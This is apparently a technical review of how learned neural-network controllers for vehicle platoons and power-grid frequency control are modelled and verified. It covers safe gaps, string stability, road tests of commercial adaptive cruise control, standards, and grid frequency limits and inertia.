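# Verifying the Safety of Learned Controllers in Vehicle Platoons and Power-Grid Frequency Control

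## How platoons and power grids are controlled, and what a learned controller changes

A vehicle platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under automatic control, often exchanging data by radio. A power grid is a network of generators, power converters and consumers that share one alternating-current frequency, nominally 50 or 60 Hz. In both systems, each part affects its neighbours. A truck that brakes hard forces the truck behind it to brake, and a generating area that runs short of power draws it from neighbouring areas. Engineers have long controlled both systems with fairly simple formulas. Researchers now also train neural networks to control them, and some try to prove that the resulting controllers are safe.

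### How a follower keeps its distance

A platoon can use little automation. Caltrans (2018), California's transport department, described a cooperative cruise control for trucks that handles only speed, while the driver steers and watches the road. Radio messages between the trucks supplement the forward sensors. In an undated research note on the same kind of system, Caltrans adds that the lead truck uses ordinary adaptive cruise control and that the drivers behind it choose a time gap.

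A time gap is a distance that grows with speed. With a headway of one second, a truck at 25 m/s keeps 25 metres, and at half the speed it keeps half the distance. (The alternative is a constant gap, the same number of metres at every speed.) *Correct Online Estimation of the Powertrain Time Constants in Adaptive Vehicular Platooning* (2026) writes the follower's spacing error as

$$e = s_p - s_f - h v_f,$$

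where $s_p$ and $s_f$ are the positions of the vehicle ahead and the follower, $v_f$ is the follower's speed and $h$ is the headway in seconds. A positive error means that the follower has dropped too far back.

The controller requests an acceleration $u$, and the engine or brake reaches it with a lag. The usual model, which *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) also adopts, is $\dot a = (u - a)/\tau$, where $a$ is the actual acceleration and $\tau$ is the engine time constant. If $\tau$ is half a second, a request for 1 m/s² produces about 0.63 m/s² after half a second and 0.86 m/s² after one second. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) adds a pure delay, during which the vehicle does not respond to the request.

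Vehicles in a platoon communicate by radio because of this lag. To hold a constant gap, a follower must match the acceleration of the vehicle ahead at every instant, but its forward sensors detect that acceleration only after it has begun to change the speed and the gap. In *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons* (2025), each vehicle therefore transmits its acceleration and its control input to the one behind. The control input is more useful because it is available before the sender's engine responds to it. Even so, most work with this vehicle model uses a time gap. String stability means that a disturbance does not grow from vehicle to vehicle, and *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* obtains only a degenerate form of it with a constant gap and identical controllers.

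### How a grid holds its frequency

All the conventional generators in a grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a training reference from the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids, describes them as one large machine whose speed is the frequency. The machine speeds up when generation exceeds demand and slows down when generation falls short.

Physics alone determines how a grid first responds to a generator failure. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai et al., 2020) describes a case in which thirty 1,000 MW generators supply 30,000 MW of demand and one of them fails. Demand stays the same, so each of the other 29 delivers an extra 34 MW, drawn from the energy of its own rotation. This stored energy is the grid's inertia. With about 4 gigawatt-seconds stored in each machine, the frequency falls from 60 Hz to about 59.7 Hz in one second.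 After about two seconds it reaches 59.5 Hz, the level at which much of the United States begins to disconnect customers.

Primary control has to act within those seconds. A governor on each generator senses the local frequency and opens or closes a valve, with no signal from outside. The standard rule is droop control, which changes a unit's power in proportion to the frequency deviation:

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P_{\max}} = -\frac{\Delta f}{R f_0}.$$

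With a typical droop $R$ of 5% and a nominal frequency $f_0$ of 60 Hz, the governor commands a change in output equal to the generator's full capacity when the deviation reaches 3 Hz. Ordinary deviations are closer to 0.06 Hz, which changes the output by 2% of capacity. Many governors also have a deadband, a small range of deviations to which they do not respond. A generator already running at full output cannot increase it.

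Because droop control is proportional, it supplies extra power only while the frequency deviates from nominal. It therefore stops the fall and steadies the frequency somewhere below 60 Hz, and secondary control then brings it back to nominal. In secondary control, a control centre typically collects frequency and power-flow measurements every two to six seconds, calculates its area's imbalance and sends new power settings to selected plants. NERC gives the timescale for secondary control as one to ten minutes.

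Solar panels, batteries and modern wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, which are power converters with no rotating mass locked to the grid's frequency. As these sources displace conventional plants, inertia falls and a failure pulls the frequency down faster. But solar plants and some batteries can cross their full range in under a second if they hold some output in reserve, whereas most conventional sources of primary response raise their output by less than 2% of capacity per second, according to Denholm and colleagues. A generator's valve and turbine largely determine the shape of its response, but an inverter's response is set in software, so someone has to choose it.

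### One equation for both

Take one vehicle, generating area or inverter and call it an agent. At time step $k$ agent $i$ has a state $x_{i,k}$, a list of the few numbers that describe it. Its next state depends on that state, on the states of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}_i$, on its command $u_{i,k}$ and on a disturbance $d_{i,k}$ from outside:

$$x_{i,k+1} = f_i\big(x_{i,k},\ \{x_{j,k}\}_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i},\ u_{i,k},\ d_{i,k}\big).$$

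Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use the linear version, in which $f_i$ is a sum of matrices times these vectors. They fill in the same equation twice:

| | Platoon | Four-area grid |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | one vehicle | one generating area |
| State | gap error, speed, acceleration | deviations of rotor angle, frequency, mechanical power and steam-valve position |
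| Neighbours | the vehicle ahead | every area with a direct connection to it |
| Command | requested acceleration | reference power |
| Outside influence | a new target speed, which enters through an imaginary vehicle at the front | a change in local load |
| Time step | 0.1 s | 1 s |

Their grid example is a secondary-control problem. For primary control the common starting point is the swing equation, which Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, write for each node $i$ as

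$$M_i \dot\omega_i = p_i - D_i\omega_i - u_i(\omega_i) - \sum_j B_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j).$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the frequency deviation, $M_i$ the inertia, $p_i$ the net power fed in and $D_i$ the natural damping from generators and loads. The command $u_i$ is the power the inverter holds back when the frequency is high or adds when it is low. The last term is the power flowing to the neighbours, which depends on the differences in phase angle $\theta$. Dividing time into short steps puts this equation in the common form too, but with a sine term.

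Substituting the chosen controller's formula for $u_{i,k}$ gives an equation for the closed loop, which is the controller and the physical system together. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an equation of this kind and applies one method to platoons, drone formations and microgrids, which are small local grids that can run by themselves. Such a method can apply to different physical systems because it needs only the functions $f_i$, a list of each agent's neighbours, the controller and the ranges of the variables. It can also split one large check into many small ones, because each agent depends only on its neighbours. Gates and colleagues note that their method applies to any system that decomposes in this way.

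The two systems still differ in a way that affects how hard they are to verify. In the simplest platoon, each vehicle affects only those behind it. Grid areas affect each other in both directions, so a disturbance can return to where it started. The shared equation makes it possible to try the same method on both systems, but a method that works on one may fail on the other.

### A small neural network as controller

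The networks in this field are tiny by current standards. A ReLU network passes its inputs through layers of the form

$$z^{\ell+1} = \max(W^\ell z^\ell + b^\ell,\ 0),$$

where the maximum applies to each entry separately, and then through a last layer without the maximum. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and biases $b$. In the platoon of Gates and colleagues each vehicle's network takes the gap error and the differences in speed and acceleration from the vehicle ahead, has two hidden layers of 15 neurons, and returns one requested acceleration. That comes to 316 adjustable numbers.

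Since $\max(y,0)$ consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear, with one linear rule for each region of the input space. Ordinary droop with a deadband $\delta$ is a ReLU network with two neurons, $\max(y-\delta,0)-\max(-y-\delta,0)$, scaled by a constant. A real engine or converter has limits, so the command saturates at an upper and a lower bound. Two further ReLU layers reproduce this saturation exactly, so one analysis can cover both it and the network.

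Imitation is the simpler way to train such a network. The network usually learns to copy model predictive control, which at every step simulates the next several steps, searches for the sequence of commands that minimises an objective function, applies the first command and starts again. Gates and colleagues ran their systems under a distributed version, recorded the optimiser's inputs and commands, and trained networks on the pairs.

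Reinforcement learning trains a controller to improve a score rather than to imitate an existing controller. Cui and colleagues score a controller by the largest frequency deviation at each node plus a small penalty for the power it uses. They trained theirs for 600 rounds, each with 800 simulated trajectories from random starting states, and adjusted the weights after every round to lower the average score. They did this by differentiating through the known swing equations, which is more direct than the trial and error that "reinforcement learning" usually suggests. Both reinforcement learning and imitation remain in use. In *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026), the automated vehicles in a platoon run a policy trained by reinforcement learning, while the drones in a formation imitate a known controller.

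Droop and cruise control work, but there are two reasons to use a learned controller. The first is computing time. Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem at every step, and Cui and colleagues note that much of the present grid lacks the communication and computing power for it. The platoon network above needs 285 multiplications. The second is the shape of the response. A straight-line response does not give the best trade-off between frequency deviation and control effort, and an inverter can follow nearly any curve within its limits. The case for learned controllers is somewhat weaker for vehicles. Zhou and colleagues argue that conventional designs often need accurate models and can become overly cautious when the dynamics are complex or uncertain. That is true, but the same complexity also makes a learned controller hard to verify.

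### Testing and proof

Cui and colleagues also trained a network with no built-in stability condition, on a standard model of the New England grid with ten generators. Its training score converged, but when they ran it as a controller, the angles and frequencies went into large, unstable oscillations. They attribute this to the fact that training can check only a finite number of trajectories. The length of each training run, just two seconds, may also have contributed, because a slowly growing oscillation changes the score little in that time, though they do not test this.

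A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state, so it can reveal a failure but cannot show that none exists. Statistical testing gives more assurance by drawing many starting states at random and bounding the probability of failure. If $N$ independent runs all succeed, the failure probability is below roughly $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Three thousand runs without a failure give a bound of one in a thousand, but a fleet that makes ten thousand trips a day could stay within that bound and still fail ten times a day. The bound also holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as the test. A rare combination, such as a short gap, a worn brake and hard braking ahead, may hardly occur in the sample, and a controller that fails in those conditions can still perform well on average.

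A proof covers every state in a stated region, including those that nobody thought to simulate. A neural-network verifier is software that tries to prove a property for all inputs in a region or find an input that breaks it, though it sometimes runs out of time before doing either. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one such verifier, starts from the premise that testing alone cannot give the guarantees that safety-critical control requires.

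### Reachable sets, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

In a simple example, the state is a single number $x$, such as a frequency deviation, with $x_{k+1} = x_k - u_k + d_k$. The controller is $u = 0.5x$, and the disturbance $d_k$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The closed loop is then $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + d_k$.

The reachable set is the set of all states that the closed loop can be in after a given time. From a start anywhere in $[-1,1]$, $x$ lies within ±0.6 after one step, ±0.4 after two and ±0.3 after three. If the danger begins at 2, those steps are safe for every such start and every disturbance in range. For a real network the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so methods compute an overapproximation, a set guaranteed to contain it. If the overapproximation is too loose, it can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. For example, a crude method that does not account for how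 $u$ depends on $x$, and lets the two vary separately, gives ±1.6 after one step and ±2.5 after two. Both bounds are correct, but the second no longer excludes the danger at 2. Reachable sets also normally cover a fixed number of steps and don't establish safety after that.

A Lyapunov function gives a guarantee with no time limit. It is an energy-like function $V$ that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. Without a disturbance, $V = x^2$ works in the example because each step reduces it to a quarter of its value, so $x$ must approach zero. With the disturbance, $V$ is sure to fall only while $|x|$ exceeds 0.2, so the state ends up within about 0.2 of zero, and a larger disturbance would widen that bound. Saturation, a limit on the control input, can invalidate the proof. Suppose $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k - u_k$ with $u = 0.7x$, which again gives $0.5x$, but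 $u$ is clipped to ±0.1. A state of 0.4 then moves to 0.38, while 0.6 moves to 0.62. The same $V$ proves stability only for $|x| < 0.5$, because beyond that it no longer decreases. A Lyapunov or barrier function offered as proof, called a certificate, is therefore only a candidate until someone has checked its conditions for every state in the region.

A barrier function proves that the system stays out of danger, whether or not it ever settles. It is a function $B$ that is non-negative on the safe states, together with a limit on how fast it may shrink, for instance $B_{k+1} \ge 0.9B_k$. Suppose $B$ is the gap to the truck ahead, in metres, minus some minimum gap. If $B$ starts at 10, it may fall to 9, then to 8.1 and so on, but it never reaches zero. It is harder to show that the truck can always stay within this limit. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the gap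 shrinks by 1 metre in the first step. It may shrink by only 0.9 metres in the next, so the truck must slow by 1 m/s in a tenth of a second. That is a deceleration of 10 m/s², which no loaded truck can deliver. A usable barrier function for vehicles therefore has to include speed as well as distance. Li and colleagues observe that Lyapunov and barrier conditions both require an inequality to hold over a whole region, so one verifier can check either.

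### Every proof is about a model

All of this reasoning holds for the physical system only as far as the equations describe it accurately. If the factor 0.5 in the example is really 0.6, the deviation settles within 0.25, so the proven limit of 0.2 is false even though the algebra was correct.

Such mismatches are common. Nearly every platoon model uses the engine time constant $\tau$, but according to *Correct Online Estimation of the Powertrain Time Constants in Adaptive Vehicular Platooning*, its exact value is rarely available because road slope, rolling resistance and air drag affect it in uncertain ways. The simple lag equation also simplifies a more detailed nonlinear model and assumes that each vehicle has a working low-level acceleration controller. For power grids, Cui and colleagues prove stability for the swing equation with fixed voltages and lossless lines. They then simulate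 a more detailed sixth-order generator model, which the theorem does not cover, so good behaviour there is evidence rather than proof.

One remedy for modeling error is to add a margin to the condition being verified. Zhou and colleagues replace the true dynamics with a neural network fitted to data, and they note that a Lyapunov condition verified on this network may not hold for the real system. They therefore require the condition to hold with a margin of at least $L_V\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ bounds the network's error and $L_V$ bounds how steeply the Lyapunov function can change. To calculate $\epsilon$, they measure the error on a grid of sample points and add an allowance for the space between the points. That allowance depends on how sharply the true dynamics can vary, which they assume is known from physics.

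## What a vehicle platoon must guarantee

A platoon controller must meet several conditions at once, and proving one does not prove the others. In the table, vehicle $i$ has speed $v_i$, acceleration $a_i$ and spacing error $e_i$, and $d_i$ is the clear distance between it and the vehicle ahead.

| Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|
| No collision | $d_i > 0$ at all times |
| Minimum gap | $d_i \ge d_{\min}$ at all times |
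| Speed limits | $0 \le v_i \le v_{\max}$ |
| Acceleration limits | $-b_i \le a_i \le a_{\max}$, where $b_i$ is the hardest braking the vehicle can deliver |
| Return to the desired spacing | $e_i$ goes to zero once the leader holds a constant speed |
| String stability | a speed disturbance is no larger at vehicle $i+1$ than at vehicle $i$ |
| Tolerance of faults and cut-ins | the safety limits still hold when a radio message is late or lost, or when another car cuts in |

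The minimum gap allows for sensor and controller errors. *Modeling and Development of Operation Guidelines for Leader-Follower Autonomous Truck-Mounted Attenuator Vehicles* (2021) covers a self-driving truck with a crash cushion that follows a lead truck at road works. The follower could technically run 5 feet behind, but the guidelines recommend at least 30 feet to allow for errors in its gap. The lead truck needs 75 feet, largely because its driver may take 2.5 seconds to react.

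The lower speed limit matters near a standstill, where a simple spacing rule can produce a negative target speed. Barkai, Kreiss and colleagues (2026), in *Transient-Safe Platooning via Dynamic Headway*, treat this limit as a hard constraint because they design for small rail pods that cannot reverse. The acceleration limits matter at every speed because they determine a vehicle's stopping distance.

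### The gap needed for an emergency stop

Suppose that two vehicles travel at the same speed $v$ and the one in front brakes as hard as it can, at $b_\ell$. It stops after $v^2/(2b_\ell)$ metres. The follower continues at speed $v$ for a delay $\delta$, which covers sensing, radio, computing and the build-up of brake pressure, and then brakes at $b_f$. It stops after $v\delta + v^2/(2b_f)$ metres. If the follower's brakes are the weaker ones, it is faster than the leader throughout the manoeuvre, so the gap keeps shrinking and is smallest at the end. The initial gap must therefore be at least

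$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\delta + \frac{v^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_f}-\frac{1}{b_\ell}\right).$$

At 25 m/s, if the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s², the second term is 13.0 metres. A delay of 0.5 seconds adds 12.5 metres, for a total of 25.5 metres. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the total is 15.5 metres.

Radio can shorten only the delay. The other 13 metres come from the difference in the vehicles' braking rates, and two vehicles with identical brakes would need 2.5 metres at the shorter delay. On a slippery road that halves both braking rates, the brake term doubles to 26 metres. The brake term also grows with the square of the speed, whereas the distance provided by a fixed time gap grows only in proportion to speed. A headway of 1.02 seconds provides the required 25.5 metres at 25 m/s, but at 30 m/s it provides only 30.6 of the required 33.8 metres.

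The formula fails if the follower has the better brakes. If the two braking rates are swapped and the half-second delay is kept, the follower needs a gap of 3 metres, because it closes in by that much during the first two seconds, before its stronger brakes make up for the delay. The formula gives −0.5 metres, which would mean that no gap is necessary. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* (2016) therefore uses a solution with separate cases. In its example, a follower at 18 m/s that can brake at 7 m/s² is behind a leader at 15 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s². The follower needs 11.9 metres more than the leader to stop, before counting any delay.

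A more general rule comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. The speeds may differ, and the follower may still be accelerating at a rate $a$ during the delay. In the form that *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses, with the symbols changed to match, the distance is

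$$v_f\delta + \frac{a\delta^2}{2} + \frac{(v_f+a\delta)^2}{2b_f} - \frac{v_\ell^2}{2b_\ell}.$$

With equal speeds and $a=0$, this reduces to the earlier formula. If the follower is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the leader brakes, the distance increases from 25.5 to 30.0 metres.

Each follower can keep this distance itself, or one vehicle, usually the leader, can manage safety for the whole platoon. *Safely Optimizing Highway Traffic* notes that under central control, vehicles may drive closer together than the pairwise rule allows while the platoon as a whole stays safe. For instance, the leader could brake no harder than the truck with the weakest brakes behind it can. That would remove the brake term, but only as long as nothing ahead forces the leader to brake harder.

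### Late messages and cut-ins

A platoon that relies on the shorter delay can crash if the radio fails. Suppose the follower in the example keeps a gap of 15.5 metres, the leader brakes fully and the message never arrives. The follower's own sensors detect the braking, but the delay is now 0.5 seconds, and the follower hits the leader after 2.8 seconds at a closing speed of about 8.6 m/s. If the radio fails during steady driving, the follower has time to drop back the extra 10 metres it now needs, though this takes ten seconds at a speed difference of 1 m/s. A proof that assumes perfect radio covers neither case. Lost packets also affect how disturbances travel down the line, and because the losses are random, *Stochastic Lp string stability analysis in predecessor-following platoons under packet losses* (2024) treats string stability probabilistically.

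A cut-in changes the gap and the speed difference in an instant. Barkai and colleagues work out which gaps are survivable when both vehicles have the same maximum braking $b$ and there is no delay:

$$d \ge d_{\min} + \max\left(0,\ \frac{v_f^2 - v_\ell^2}{2b}\right).$$

Suppose a car enters at 15 m/s in front of a follower travelling at 25 m/s. If both brake at 6 m/s², the follower travels 33.3 metres farther than the car before stopping, but a one-second time gap gives it only 25 metres. The follower can therefore have exactly the spacing that its controller aims for and still be unable to avoid a crash. This is a weakness of the time gap itself, which ignores the speed of the vehicle ahead.

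Barkai and colleagues repair it by adding $(v_f^2-v_\ell^2)/(2b)$ to the desired spacing of the first follower. The extra distance vanishes once the speeds match, so the platoon returns to its ordinary time gap. They then prove by induction that if the first follower stays safe and never rolls backwards, each vehicle behind it keeps at least its standstill distance. The proof requires identical vehicles that start in perfect formation and exchange accelerations over a perfect radio link. They provide simulations, not a proof, for less ideal conditions.

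Even this proof applies only if the vehicle cutting in leaves enough room. No controller can guarantee safety after every cut-in, because a car can enter so close and so slowly that full braking cannot prevent a collision. A realistic requirement is therefore conditional, and RSS makes the condition explicit. It aims to ensure that a vehicle never causes an accident, though the vehicle may still be in one that others cause.

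### Why a chain of stable vehicles can be unstable

The remaining requirements concern ordinary driving. A vehicle is locally stable if its spacing error dies out when the vehicle ahead holds a constant speed. String stability, by contrast, compares neighbours. Let the speed of vehicle $i$ vary around the cruising speed as a small sine wave of frequency $\omega$ and amplitude $V_i(\omega)$. The gain from one vehicle to the next is

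$$\gamma(\omega) = \frac{V_{i+1}(\omega)}{V_i(\omega)},$$

and the platoon is string stable if $\gamma(\omega) \le 1$ at every frequency. For very slow changes the gain is 1, because each follower eventually adopts the new speed. Definitions vary. Rashid, Siddique and Hasan (2018), in *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies*, compare spacing errors instead of speeds and require a ratio strictly below 1. They derived the resulting conditions in HOL Light, a program that checks every step of a proof, for conventional control formulas and identical vehicles.

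Even a gain of 1.05 causes large slowdowns toward the back of a long platoon. If the lead vehicle slows by 1 m/s, the first follower slows by 1.05 m/s, the tenth by 1.63 and the twentieth by 2.65. If the lead vehicle slows by 5 m/s, the twentieth follower slows by more than 13 m/s, from 25 m/s to below 12. With a gain of 0.95, the twentieth follower would slow by 1.8 m/s instead.

Each of those followers may be perfectly stable on its own. Consider a common model of cruise control,

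$$\dot v_f = k_1(d - d_0 - h v_f) + k_2(v_\ell - v_f),$$

where $d_0$ is the gap at standstill, $h$ is the headway, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ determine how strongly the vehicle responds to the gap and to the speed difference. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give general stability conditions for such models. Here, without delays, positive values of $k_1$ and $k_2$ are enough for local stability, but string stability also requires

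$$k_1h^2 + 2k_2h \ge 2.$$

For one real car on its shortest setting, road measurements gave $k_1 = 0.052$, $k_2 = 0.338$ and $h = 0.82$ seconds. The car is locally stable, and its error behind a leader at steady speed shrinks by almost two thirds every five seconds. But it fails the string condition, whose left side is only 0.59. The gain peaks at about 1.13 for speed waves with a period of about 40 seconds, and the car's measured sensing delay of 0.95 seconds raises that peak to about 1.28. The follower reacts late and has to brake harder than the leader did to recover the gap before it settles, so the vehicle behind it faces a larger dip in speed.

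The condition also limits how short the gap can be. With the same $k_1$ and $k_2$, this car would need a headway of about 2.5 seconds, or 62 metres at 25 m/s, to be string stable even without the delay. A better-tuned controller can use a much shorter one. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) simulates vehicles linked by radio on an aggressive standard driving cycle. Disturbances grow along the line at a headway of 0.2 seconds but not above about 0.4 seconds.

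A platoon that fails the test amplifies disturbances only at some frequencies, where the gain exceeds 1. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, fitted a model to a 2015 luxury electric car and found it string unstable, yet moderately long simulated platoons of that car damped some disturbances. *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons* (2017) defines string stability with bounds that do not depend on the number of vehicles, so vehicles can join or leave without invalidating the result. Certificates of string stability for learned controllers need the same property to cover long platoons.

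A string-stable platoon still needs the safe gap. String stability limits how much a disturbance grows, but a full emergency stop can cause a collision even if the disturbance doesn't grow. However, Korbmacher and colleagues describe a stricter version that forbids oscillation as well as growth and guarantees collision avoidance during car-following.

### Road tests of commercial cruise control

The car in the example comes from *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019), the most detailed road test of that question. The researchers tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. Each test car used adaptive cruise control to follow a lead car, which drove set speed profiles that included sudden dips of 6 to 20 mph. GPS receivers recorded both cars over more than 1,200 miles of driving. The researchers then fitted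 the model above, with a sensing delay added, to each test car at its shortest and longest gap settings. All fourteen combinations of car and setting were string unstable.

Those verdicts depend on the fitted model, so the team checked one of them directly. Seven identical cars, all on the shortest setting, followed a lead car at 50 mph, and the lead car braked quickly to 44. Each follower slowed more than the one before it. The last had lost 25 mph when it fell below the minimum speed of its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver in control. (Korbmacher and colleagues give the last car's speed loss as 19 mph, but that is the increase over the lead car's loss.) The speed loss grew from 6 to 25 mph over seven followers, an average gain of 1.23 per car. In simulations with the fitted model, the last car slowed only to about 34 mph, so if anything the model understated the problem.

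The seven models differed widely. In simulated platoons with the same 6 mph dip in speed, one compact hybrid stayed within its limits in lines of up to 15 vehicles, while a mid-size SUV on its shortest following setting failed in any line longer than four. Some runs ended in collisions, although the simulations left out the automatic emergency braking that real cars have.

*Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analyses two proving-ground campaigns from 2019, with five cars in Sweden and ten in Hungary, and also finds commercial cruise control string unstable. For human drivers in the Swedish campaign, 87.5% of the estimated gains were below 1. That comparison makes human drivers look somewhat more stable than they are. Korbmacher and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which 22 human drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam with no outside cause. Longer gaps are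 associated with stable behaviour in a collection of European test data, but Gunter and colleagues found every car unstable even on its longest setting.

In *Platoon of SAE Level-2 Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Knoop, Wang and colleagues (2019) drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km. Level 2 on the scale of the engineering society SAE means that the car controls both speed and steering while the driver supervises. Other drivers kept cutting in, which made it hard to hold the line together, and platoons of more than three or four cars became too unstable to be suitable. Commercial Level 2 systems respond to the vehicle ahead without radio. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2014 comparison in which the same four-car line was string unstable with sensors alone and string stable once the cars exchanged data by radio.

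Most of these cars date from 2019 or earlier, and newer software may behave better. Still, Korbmacher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that commercial systems were not string stable, because manufacturers accept a slow response in exchange for a smooth ride. The harm in the trials was growing speed swings and systems that switched off. On the road, according to *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025), string instability can cause congestion and make rear-end collisions more likely. There appears to be no public collection of platoon crash reports from which to estimate the added collision risk.

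### Standards, deployment and regulation in 2026

ISO 20035 is the international standard for cooperative adaptive cruise control. Its first edition is ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2019), which ISO confirmed in 2024 after a review. The standard covers only speed control that keeps a time gap, and a supervising driver remains responsible. Every system must have radar, lidar, a camera or a similar sensor in addition to radio. The introduction lists strong damping of traffic disturbances as a benefit, but the table of contents shows no separate test for it. The headings cover communication range, lane and distance accuracy, operating modes, set speed and time gap. A draft amendment, DIN's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), was open for public comment in Germany until 20 July 2026.

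ISO 20035 excludes platoons that run at very short gaps under a shared strategy. ISO 4272, *Intelligent transport systems* (2022), covers some truck platoons of this kind. It sets requirements and tests for joining and leaving a platoon, for steady cruising, and for other vehicles that cut in or out. It applies to heavy trucks of different brands and fleets, at SAE Levels 1 and 2, with a driver on board each truck. The brake term in the safe-gap formula is important for mixed-brand platoons because trucks of different makes and loads will rarely brake alike.

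Trials of such systems have been small. *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* (Jiang and Shahbakhti, 2023) reports on two heavy trucks with Level 2 systems that made 41 platooning trips between Calgary and Edmonton. In 2026, commercial attention is on trucks that drive themselves individually. *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reports that Volvo trucks running Waabi's software now carry freight to a customer's delivery points. *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026) reports that Kodiak, a competitor, plans to remove the safety observer from its trucks between the two cities by the end of the year. A truck that drives itself saves the cost of a driver without having to follow another truck. This probably weakens the business case for platoons, though it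 does not show that work on them has stopped.

American regulation is moving in the same direction. *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) describes the national strategy that the US Department of Transportation released on 3 September 2026. The strategy changes no rules itself. Its main item for trucking is a plan for rules on how federal safety regulations, which assume a human at the wheel, should apply to trucks with automated driving systems. A platoon that follows ISO 4272 has a driver in every cab, so that assumption still holds.

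There appears to be no published account of a deployed platoon with a learned controller controlling its speed. Manufacturers do not publish their cruise-control software, so outsiders cannot rule out that such a platoon exists. The closest large test took place in November 2022, when researchers used controllers trained by reinforcement learning to drive 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes it as the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic. The vehicles drove among ordinary traffic to damp stop-and-go waves, which is a string-stability goal, but they did not form a closely spaced platoon.

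## What frequency control must guarantee

After a disturbance, a grid's frequency must not move too far from nominal or change too fast, and it must settle close to nominal again. The areas of the grid must stay synchronized, the units that respond must stay within their power and energy limits, and oscillations must not grow. As with platoons, a controller can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

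### Official limits

Regulators and grid operators set numbers for the frequency itself. In Great Britain, where the nominal frequency is 50 Hz, a falling frequency passes these limits:

| Frequency | Limit in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz | bottom of the standard range; the frequency must return to it within 15 minutes |
| 49.5 Hz | lowest permitted settled frequency; after a deeper dip, the frequency must return to it within one minute |
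| 49.2 Hz | lowest permitted momentary frequency |
| 48.8 Hz | first stage of automatic load shedding |
| 47.8 Hz | last stage of automatic load shedding |

The first three rows follow from the legal tolerances in *Frequency quality defining parameters referred to in Article 127*. The last two come from NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025), an annual risk assessment by Britain's grid operator. Load shedding is a last resort in which relays cut off blocks of customers until demand matches the remaining generation.

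Grids start shedding load at different frequencies. The draft annex to the European Commission's *network code on electricity emergency and restoration* (2016) sets the threshold at 49 Hz in continental Europe, between 48.7 and 48.8 Hz in the Nordic countries, and at 48.85 Hz in Ireland. The first step removes 5% of the load, or 6% in Ireland. The continental European threshold is 2% below nominal, while the 59.5 Hz threshold in much of the United States is only 0.8% below. A proof that the frequency stays within 1% of nominal would therefore rule out load shedding in Europe but not in those parts of the United States.

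### How fast the frequency falls

In the first moments after a generator fails, the fall depends only on the power shortfall and the inertia. Let $E_0$ be the energy that the rotating machines store at the nominal frequency $f_0$. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at frequency $f$ they store $E = E_0(f/f_0)^2$. If demand exceeds generation by $\Delta P$, the machines lose energy at that rate:

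$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{2E_0 f}{f_0^2}\,\dot f = -\Delta P.$$

The inertia constant $H$ is the stored energy divided by the power rating $S$ of the system, and its unit is the second. Setting $E_0 = HS$ and $f = f_0$ gives the initial rate of change:

$$\dot f = -\frac{\Delta P}{S}\cdot\frac{f_0}{2H}.$$

Summing the swing equation over all nodes gives the same formula, because the flows between nodes cancel and neither damping nor control has acted yet.

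If a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 5% of its power, its frequency falls at about 0.31 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz after 3.2 seconds if nothing responds. With an inertia constant of 2 seconds, the frequency falls at about 0.63 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz after 1.6 seconds, so a controller has half as long to act.

NESO's planning figures agree with the formula. The operator is preparing for the loss of a single 1,800 MW source and wants the frequency to fall no faster than 0.5 Hz per second. This requires 90 gigavolt-ampere-seconds (GVA·s) of stored energy after the loss, since $50 \times 1.8 / (2 \times 90) = 0.5$. The lost unit itself stored about 12 GVA·s, so the grid needs 102 GVA·s before the fault.

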